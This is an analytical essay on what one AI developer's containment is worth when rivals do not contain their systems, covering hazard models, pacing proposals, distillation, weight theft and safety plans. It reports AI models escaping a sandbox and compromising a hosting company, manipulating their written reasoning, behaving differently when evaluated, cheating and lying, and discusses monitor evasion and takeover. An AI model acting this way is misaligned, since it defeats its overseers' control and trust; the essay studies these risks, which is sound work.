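# What one AI developer's containment is worth when its competitors do not contain their systems

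## What containment buys and how competitors can use it up

Containment, in AI safety, means restricting what an AI system can access or do, to limit the harm it can cause even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability), both contain their strongest systems while they train and test them. But a company can contain only its own systems. If a competitor soon trains an equally capable system and runs it without restrictions, the careful company may have delayed a disaster by only a few months. Some people think this delay is worth little unless the same restrictions bind everyone. Others think a few months could be worth a great deal to a developer that uses them well. Still others think that restraint by the careful developers alone makes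 things worse.

### Containing one system and slowing the next

Developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that score well, not by specifying its goals directly, and the outputs that score well can differ from what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system that acquired unintended goals through training might conceal what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing them. The worst outcome is loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

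*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes temporary loss of control, and it focuses mainly on risks inside the companies. If developers hand AI research over to misaligned AI agents, those agents could sabotage the tests of the next system, and the developer would then unknowingly put a misaligned successor to work. So containment has to cover the systems a developer uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

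In practice, much of containment is computer security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security measures as separate safeguards. It describes the security measures as limits on what AI systems can access or affect, which is what this report means by containment. The company runs code that its models write inside stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments), cuts riskier work off from the internet, and keeps testing these boundaries against simulated attacks. If a monitoring alert suggests that a system has crossed a critical boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

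These restrictions can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions this among a string of incidents reported across all the major AI labs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the episode showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports that the company can depend less and less on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and partly because they can do more without it.

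Even where the restrictions hold, the system behind them is as misaligned as before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says of the company's own incidents that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but do not address why a model took them. Containment can therefore be thought of as a delay, meaning the extra time, compared with no containment, before some developer's dangerous system acts without effective restrictions. The system that ends the delay may belong to a different developer from the one that contained its own.

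Much of the 2026 debate is about pacing, which means deliberately improving AI capabilities more slowly than a developer could, without stopping. Pacing delays the arrival of a more capable system, while containment limits one that already exists. OpenAI did both in August 2026. Alongside its new sandboxes, it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause keeps a model from the public but does not by itself slow the training of the next one.

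Pacing and containment affect the race differently because they use up different amounts of a developer's lead, the time until a given competitor has a system as capable as the leading developer's present one. A leader that paces itself lets its competitors catch up, while one that contains its systems without pacing itself can keep training and loses only the time and computing power that containment takes. OpenAI puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and says that securing its research environments has delayed frontier research.

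### Three ways to lose the delay

The most direct loss comes when a rival's unrestricted system does the harm anyway. A critic raises this concern in an online exchange titled *It is pretty plausible to me that AI control is quite easy*. (AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely out of systems that may be trying to subvert their developers.) The critic imagines Lab A, which contains its system well and wants to use it to work out how to align a more capable successor. Lab B is about two months behind and less careful. Lab A must finish within two months, scale up before it is ready, or hope that Lab B causes no catastrophe. Buck Shlegeris, who had made the claim in the title, agreed with the concern. He had meant only that control removes most of the risk of roughly human-level scheming systems directly causing catastrophes.

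Commercial pressure can also end the delay if the careful developer loosens its own restrictions to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the field's basic problems that competition may force companies to trade faster releases against spending on risk reduction. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause training if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that competition wears down promises, but weaker evidence that it wears down containment, because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The new policy also commits Anthropic to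 matching a competitor's safeguards where these work better and cost about the same, so competition can occasionally strengthen safeguards.

Finally, a rival can shorten the lead by taking what the leader has made. The most common method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it illicitly, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, had made similar accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says such campaigns give the companies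 running them "significantly shorter" development timelines, though its summary gives no figure in months.

Anthropic says the copy is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It mostly means safeguards against misuse, such as help with bioweapons, but containment is even less likely to carry over. A sandbox runs on the developer's computers and is not part of the model, so anyone who copies the model has to build a new one.

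Distillation requires access to a system's outputs. A developer that keeps its strongest system in-house denies outsiders that access, and one that sells access can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. It is unclear how much of the developer's lead this restores, since a copier may get most of the benefit from a small part of the data.

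Theft needs no such access. Dan Braun, in the post *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, argues that the most capable state hackers would try hard to steal any model dangerous enough to need control, and that current developers are not on track to stop them. A thief who takes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gets the whole system without the containment. One reply to Braun accepts that security may matter more than technical safety work done in advance, but argues that theft is not obviously fatal, because a developer can still get safe and useful work out of the copies it holds. Containment and protection against theft also overlap somewhat. In 2026, for example, Anthropic blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, which hinders thieves as well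 as a model trying to get out.

### The simplest case

Suppose that the leader's new system is dangerous from the day it is ready, and that the leader's restrictions on it hold for *B* months. A rival matches the system after *L* months, where *L* is the lead, and the rival's own restrictions then hold for another *R* months. The leader's system is loose at month *B* and the rival's at month *L* + *R*. The first uncontained system therefore appears at

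min(*B*, *L* + *R*),

the smaller of the two. Without containment at the leader it would have appeared at month 0, so this is also the time bought.

Suppose the leader's restrictions hold for 12 months (*B* = 12), the rival needs three months to catch up (*L* = 3), and the rival loses control of its system two weeks later (*R* = 0.5). These figures are assumed. The first uncontained system appears after 3.5 months, and the other 8.5 months of the leader's containment do not delay it further. Doubling *B* to 24 would not delay it either. If the rival's restrictions held for 12 months instead, *L* + *R* would be 15, and the delay would be the full 12 months that the leader's own restrictions allow.

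Each kind of loss reduces a different variable. A careless rival means a small *R*. Copying and theft reduce *L*. If distillation cuts the rival's catching-up time from three months to one, the delay shrinks from 3.5 months to 1.5. Commercial pressure reduces *B*. If the catching-up time is still three months, the leader could loosen its restrictions until they held for only four months without changing the date of the first uncontained system, because the rival would still have one first. Loosening them further would bring that date forward only if they held for less than 3.5 months.

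With several rivals, the relevant figure is the smallest *L* + *R* among them. If five competitors contain their systems for a year but a sixth fails at month 3.5, the containment by the other five does not help. *L* also depends on more than one route to the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses the release of models that can serve both attack and defence, and starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to a comparable capability. In Commey's model, a rival has several independent routes, such as its own research, theft and distillation. Each route has a constant rate of success, and the rates add. A rival that would need an average of 12 months by its own research, or 6 months by copying, needs an average of only 4 months when it tries both (1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4).

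### A version with hazards

The formula assumes that containment works perfectly until a known date and then fails. Real restrictions only lower the chance of a catastrophe, and an uncontained system may run for months without causing one. A more realistic model uses a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

Suppose the leader's system carries a 5% monthly hazard of catastrophe if uncontained and 1% if contained. Three rivals match it at month 3, and from then on each adds 5% a month, or 1% if it contains its system too. The chance of catastrophe over a year is 1 − e^(−sum), where the sum is the total of each hazard multiplied by the number of months it lasts. Commey uses the same formula for the chance that someone has obtained a capability by a given date.

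| | Leader, 12 months | Three rivals, 9 months each | Sum | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contains | 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 | 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 | 1.95 | 86% |
| Only the leader contains | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 | 1.47 | 77% |
| All four contain | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 27 × 0.01 = 0.27 | 0.39 | 32% |

The leader has cut its own hazard by four fifths, but the chance of catastrophe over the year has fallen by only nine percentage points. The reduction is this small almost entirely because of the rivals that arrive after month 3. During the first three months, when the leader's system is the only one of its kind, containment lowers the chance of catastrophe from 14% (a summed hazard of 0.15) to 3% (0.03). Once the rivals arrive, the combined hazard is 16% a month with the leader's containment and 20% without it. The leader's containment delays the point at which a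 catastrophe becomes more likely than not from 5.7 months to 7.1, or by about six weeks. If all four developers contain their systems, that point comes at 19.6 months.

In this example, the leader's containment matters more when its rivals are also careful. If the three rivals contain their systems and the leader does not, the chance of catastrophe is 58%. If the leader contains its system too, the chance falls to 32%. That is a drop of 26 percentage points, compared with nine when the leader acts alone. The drop is smaller when the leader acts alone because a rival is likely to cause a disaster even if the leader does not.

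Nobody has measured these hazards, and 5% a month is very high. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is a hazard of about 0.09% a month. But the comparison between the three cases still holds at lower hazards. Dividing every hazard in the example by 50 makes the yearly chances 3.8%, 2.9% and 0.8%. Containment by the leader alone then removes about a quarter of the risk, and containment by all four developers removes about four fifths.

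The result depends more on two assumptions than on the numbers. One is that hazards add up, which requires that a failure at one company neither causes nor prevents one at another. Commey notes that treating routes as independent rules out common shocks, and the same limitation applies here. Simple addition would give the wrong answer if all the systems shared a hidden fault and failed together, or if a small accident at one company frightened the others into taking more care.

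The other assumption is that any one failure harms everyone. Published models of AI races often rely on something similar, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a shared risk of disaster in its model of competing firms. The assumption is clearly right for human extinction but wrong for a break-in at another company. Two break-ins are worse than one, so a leader that prevents its own has prevented harm whatever its rivals do. Braun accepts this when he lists the conditions under which control would still be useful despite theft, though he adds that the argument is much weaker for models capable of existential harm. The bleak calculation above therefore applies to the largest disasters, and containment by one developer looks considerably better against smaller ones.

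### What a developer can do with the time

The value of the delay also depends on whether anyone uses it to lower rivals' hazards. In the example, the leader's containment takes 0.48 off the sum over the year. Suppose that work done in the first three months lowered each rival's hazard from 5% to 3% a month. That would take off a further 0.54, more than the leader's whole year of containment, and lower the chance of catastrophe from 77% to 61%. There are four main ways to try to lower rivals' hazards.

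Safety research is the obvious use of the time containment provides, and the contained system can do some of it, which it could not if it were switched off. In the comments under Braun's post, a defender of control imagines huge amounts of AI labour going into a cheaper and more robust way of aligning AI systems, which matters because a rival in a hurry will adopt only a cheap method. Some useful work needs no breakthrough. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to tasks a model could cheat on. In a later experiment it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and the model became willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. The month was long enough for Anthropic to find many of the faults in its own environments, but it did nothing for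 those of other companies.

Defenders can also use the delay to prepare for systems that someone else fails to contain. Pachocki describes the present as a "narrow window" for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. The US government allowed something similar in June 2026, when it let Anthropic restore access to its restricted Mythos 5 model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Commey counts such access as a head start only if the defenders have their protection in place, and not merely the model, before adversaries obtain a substitute and before any public release. If defenders need two months on average and adversaries three, and no public release intervenes, the defenders finish first only 60% of the time. The benefit of these defences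 can outlast the delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired.

Developers can also gather evidence by studying a contained system. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold in August partly to run smaller ones, observe how the models behaved and check its safeguards. Such evidence can help a developer decide whether to go on, and it may persuade people outside the company that the danger is real. But it is becoming harder to interpret. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour accordingly, so a few months without incident in a sandbox may be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

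The remaining use is negotiation, which directly affects *R*, how long rivals contain their own systems. Pachocki wants shared safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and Anthropic says that coordinated pacing across the field must be verifiable. An agreement on containment could require less than either. In the scenario sketched in reply to Braun, China has stolen the model, and the other side needs China only to slow down and keep its copy from escaping. Even that would take time to arrange, and with the figures used earlier, six months of talks would end about ten weeks after the first uncontained system appeared, unless the rivals agreed to contain their systems during the talks.

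## The view that the delay is worth little unless competitors are bound too

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, disagreed the next day. Its reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary.

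Lifland writes about pacing rather than containment, and about countries more than companies. But the reasoning also applies to one company that contains its own systems. It needs three premises:

1. Making the risk very small takes longer than any lead lasts.
2. One dangerous system running without effective restrictions is enough for a catastrophe.
3. Competitors will not restrain themselves just because the leader has.

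If all three are true, the leader's delay ends before anyone knows how to make such systems safe, and someone else's unrestricted system then causes the harm. In the notation used earlier, the time gained is at most *L* + *R*, and the safety work takes far longer than that.

### How long safety takes

This view depends most on its premise about time. Suppose researchers needed four months to work out how to make a dangerous system safe, and the leader was six months ahead. The leader could contain its system, finish the work and give the method to its rivals before they needed it. Its delay would then be worth a great deal, even if one uncontained system could cause a catastrophe and no rival intended to slow down.

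People who hold this view think the real figures are very different. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, puts the raw US lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a pause by the US alone might gain only around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks).

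Estimates of the time needed run to years or decades. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough. With a gap this wide, it hardly matters whether the lead is six months or twelve. The argument depends on the estimate of the time needed, and nobody has a good way of measuring that.

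Part of the case for a long wait is that developers have not yet solved easier problems. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still find inputs that make leading models do what their developers forbid, and that the models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. The harder problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues would therefore lift the halt only under strict conditions. These might include a record of researchers successfully solving alignment problems over several years, which a six-month delay could not provide even with extra researchers.

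Even if contained AI systems could do alignment research much faster than people, Lifland does not think we would be only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones are more dangerous to build. They add that developers would need either systems that are already aligned or AI control that works on misaligned ones, and they think neither is likely. They allow that having AI systems do the research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. This seems to me a good argument against relying on contained systems to solve alignment, but it does not show that their work would be useless.

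Amodei's estimate of the time needed is much shorter. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive or cheat in any significant way and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He also wants the US to seek coordination with China, so the disagreement is about how much depends on that coordination. Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

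Some of this disagreement may be about whether the goal is to reduce the risk or to make it very small. A year or two of delay could greatly reduce a large risk without making it very small. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, for example, would be a huge improvement but would still leave an appalling risk.

### Whether restraint spreads by itself

Scher and colleagues assume that a single uncontained system is enough to cause a disaster because they are concerned with superintelligence, which they write would threaten everyone if anyone built it, anywhere on earth. Their argument does not depend on this premise holding for smaller accidents.

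Some of the evidence that rivals will not follow a careful developer comes from the developers' own staff. On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and Pachocki both signed.

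According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the key sentence of the petition is about the pressure on every company and every country not to slow down on its own. Some signatories put it more strongly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, as writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do.

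State legislators have since reached a similar conclusion. In a September statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to immediately agree on a framework among themselves.

The petition expresses only part of Lifland's view. Its signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but do not ask anyone to do so yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The petition supports the premise about competitors but gives no figure for how long safety will take, so Amodei could sign it while disagreeing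 with Lifland about the time needed.

Claims by a company's staff that it cannot act alone also deserve a little suspicion, because this is a convenient belief for the company. Within weeks of the petition, OpenAI had paused some of its training on its own. Anthropic has since committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days between developing a model and using it for AI research. These small steps suggest that competition limits how far a company will go alone but does not prevent it from acting.

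Amodei thinks that restraint spreads more easily than this. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but considers the standard that Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". The mechanism is plausible for practices that help with hiring and require little sacrifice. But companies that become interested in a practice may not adopt it, and a company that copies a rival's safety testing has not agreed to give up a year of progress. Lifland's argument can still hold if companies copy a good deal from each other, as long as the copying falls well short of the years of restraint that he thinks necessary.

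### Pause first, then negotiate

Holders of this view still recommend slowing down before there is an agreement. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. The group calls this fallback Plan B. It includes efforts to slow China down, which Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, calls sabotage.

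Westover, writing on the same group's blog, suggests domestic regulation as the opening step. One version would forbid companies from using any AI model less than six months old for AI research. Another would limit the computing power they use for such research, perhaps to zero. Meanwhile the companies would secure themselves against state hackers and work on alignment.

The group considers two possible agreements. Under Plan A, the US and China pause briefly, then resume training under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Plan S is a much longer halt. The group has some sympathy for Plan S, but thinks that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Plan A makes more sense if an agreement is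 likely to be unstable and somewhat more capable systems would help with safety, while Plan S is better if the agreement would last and those systems would mostly add danger.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is the detailed version of Plan S. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when they wrote, which used about four times the permitted amount. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

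The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on training. It cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then require no approval.

These rules would bind competitors more tightly than a shared containment rule, and they would take effect earlier. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They argue that once such a system exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive checks. A shared containment rule would have that problem from the start because it applies to systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do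 not yet have the political will for their agreement, and they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A later section considers whether such an agreement could hold.

### What a short delay is still worth

The weakest step is from "not enough" to "worth little", and the AI Futures Project's own figures count against it. In the August post, the group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good domestic regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain. On these numbers, though, the sum of the hazards used earlier falls from 1.39 to 0.51, so regulation without any agreement removes nearly two thirds of it.

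Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement would lower the chance of takeover to 10%, and that the time gained gives negotiators a one-in-four chance of reaching one. The prospect of an agreement then lowers the average risk by 7.5 percentage points, to 32.5%. The slowdown alone removes 35 points, so on these numbers most of the benefit does not depend on China signing an agreement.

The group sees some value in a short delay, mainly because of what can be done in that time. Lifland calls waiting periods of 60 to 90 days helpful, though he expects them to postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. They expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly once AI systems do most AI research, an "intelligence explosion"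 that they estimate a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and want governments to use the year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

A delay could help bring about an agreement for two reasons. Westover argues that outsiders find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop later, when things become dangerous, whereas a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now shows that it is serious. An early pause also leaves more time for talks. Larsen and Dean add that auditors could check how each company uses its computing power, so that competitors need not take a claim of restraint on trust. If that worked, it would be less safe to assume that rivals will not follow. The AI Futures Project already says that China might follow a US slowdown, because China too wants development to go safely.

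The group has moved towards acting first. In AI 2040, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but the August post suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. In August, the group's members still disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively right away. Some thought this would clearly be good, and others thought it neutral or only weakly good. By December, Lifland was presenting an immediate pause as the group's view.

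A serious drawback of pausing first is that it uses up the lead Plan B depends on. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder. If China needs a year to catch up with a halted US, six months of failed talks would use about half of it. The group expects China to want an agreement partly because it is behind, so a shrinking lead might also weaken the American position in the talks. The group replies that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that a pause spent on better security could even leave the US further ahead at the level of capability that matters, because at present China might steal the most powerful systems soon after American companies build them. The security argument is persuasive only if security improves quickly.

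These arguments support a company that contains its systems but keeps training less strongly than they support a country that pauses. The group estimates that a halt would extend the US lead from between four and eight months to about twelve, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Containment without a halt loses most of that gain, because the leader keeps producing better models and algorithms for others to distil or steal. It is also a weaker signal, since competitors can see a cancelled training run more easily than a well-built sandbox, and a company still training at full speed has not shown that it would give up its lead. But containment uses up less of the lead than a halt would, so the company has more left to bargain with if talks begin.

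## The view that a lead is valuable if it is spent well

A lead can be used for more than bargaining. On another view, the length of the lead matters less than how much safety work the leader does before it ends. The leader has the most capable system in the world, and until a rival matches it, only the leader can cause a disaster with a system that strong or use one for safety work. Containment lets the leader start that work with a system it does not yet trust.

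People who hold this view expect less of a short delay than Lifland does. They think the leader only has to leave the overall risk clearly lower than if it had spent the same months training a more capable system, even if it has not made AI safe by the time its rivals catch up.

### Plans for ten years and for nine months

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, ranks strategies by the political will they need. The amount of political will also determines how much time there is for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, during which developers invest heavily in safety while capabilities rise slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and the time goes into a focused safety effort.

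Plan C relies on the leading company alone. It uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, and aims to hand further work over quickly to AI systems it has some reason to trust, even if the arrangement is "janky". In Plan D, the company's leadership gives little support. A small internal team with limited computing power gets what safety research it can out of the models and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody is making an effort and the priority is to create some political will.

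In 2025 he put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He still concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. By 2026 he had raised his figure for Plan A to about 19%, because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan.

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five other people. It uses the same letters for its plans, but its Plan B is a campaign to sabotage China's AI development. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates for it, which assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the six authors put on each plan actually happening.

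| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of misaligned takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's development | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
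| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but in his estimates Plan C adds only about five weeks to Plan D and lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Domestic regulation adds nearly five months more and lowers the risk by only another five points. The five weeks alone can hardly explain a drop as large as 15 points. Plan C also assumes a company whose leaders take misalignment seriously enough to give up part of their lead, and much of the improvement presumably comes from having such people in charge.

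According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the risk left under Plan C at about 20%, while Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, put it at roughly 70%. Compared with their figures for Plan D, which rest on somewhat different assumptions, spending the lead removes over half of the risk by Greenblatt's estimates but only about a fifth by Kokotajlo's. Their group calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months is too little time for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

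### Why later months are worth more

In his September essay, Amodei judges proposals to slow down by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He saw no good answer for the weak models of 2023, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, assuming developers use it to advance alignment.

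The claim that time is valuable does not imply that one company can gain that much of it. Amodei expects the time to come from coordinated pacing, first among companies in democratic countries and then globally. Anthropic's unilateral step is to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to that of employees. They can usefully check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not lengthen its lead.

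A shorter lead might still produce a year or two of safety research if AI systems do much of the work. Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, a set of rough working notes published with AI 2040, is based on this idea. It is written for Plan C, which here means that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. The roadmap advises the company to keep improving its systems until they could, if trustworthy, do all the remaining safety research and run AI development. The company should then stop making them more capable in general and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy.

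They prefer a late pause because the best available systems speed up safety research more as they improve, and because stronger systems are also more informative to study. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that when AI multiplies the labour going into AI research in general by *s*, it multiplies the labour going into safety research by

*s*^0.6.

The exponent is below one because safety research is conceptually less clear than general research and its results are harder to check. If AI speeds up general research threefold, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and if it speeds up general research fifteenfold, safety research goes about five times as fast. A four-month lead would then be worth almost eight months of unaided safety research if the company used it at the threefold speedup, and about 20 months if it waited for the fifteenfold speedup. That is within the range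 Amodei has in mind, but far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues are prepared to wait.

The calculation overstates the leader's advantage, because more labour does not provide the computing power for experiments or the judgement to choose good ones. Rivals also speed up once they have similar systems, so a six-month lead today may be shorter by the time the leader wants to use it.

Waiting also means working with a more dangerous system, so the plan depends on containment. Greenblatt and Larsen think monitoring and restrictions will probably still work at the level where they want to pause, but they are unsure. They accept some extra risk of losing control on the way there in exchange for more time at the level where safety work is fastest. If the restrictions failed earlier than they expect, the company would lose control of its system before it had used its lead.

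They make an exception for a company with poor security whose foreign rivals advance mainly by taking its models and algorithms. Such a company gives up almost nothing by slowing down early, because its rivals slow down too. It could move only as fast as they would have on their own, which would give it the longest possible time to prepare.

### How months become safety

The company mainly uses the time for alignment work. It has its contained system run experiments, build tests and look for ways to train a successor that can be trusted. Much of this work involves deliberately creating models with known faults to find out which methods detect or remove them. A method that works makes the company's next system safer, but it protects people from a rival's system only once the rival adopts it too.

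Good security for the model's weights stops a rival from obtaining the leader's system without its restrictions, and preserves the months of lead that the leader means to use. Good security also makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with training and make the system secretly loyal to them, which would be disastrous in a system about to take over the company's research. But it has no effect on a system that a rival trains itself.

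Defences such as repaired software and better protection against engineered diseases work against any developer's system, whether or not that developer cooperates. Amodei worries about an attack by a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A few months of software repairs could help a great deal against such an attack, whoever had built the agents.

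Greenblatt and Larsen nevertheless give defences a fairly low priority in Plan C, because the company will soon have to hand over to systems substantially smarter than people. Ordinary repairs may do little against a misaligned system that capable. The case for spending the lead on defence is therefore strongest if the danger comes from the next generation or two of AI agents.

The lead should end with a handover to an AI successor that the leader has better reason to trust. AI systems would then make the strategic decisions and do nearly all the work of building and aligning later systems. This protects people from the leader's later systems if the trust is justified, but if it isn't, the leader has given up its power to correct the mistake.

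Whether the handover also protects people from rivals depends on what the successor does next. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways it could keep anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence:

- It finds a method of alignment cheap enough for rivals to adopt.
- It stays ahead of every rival.
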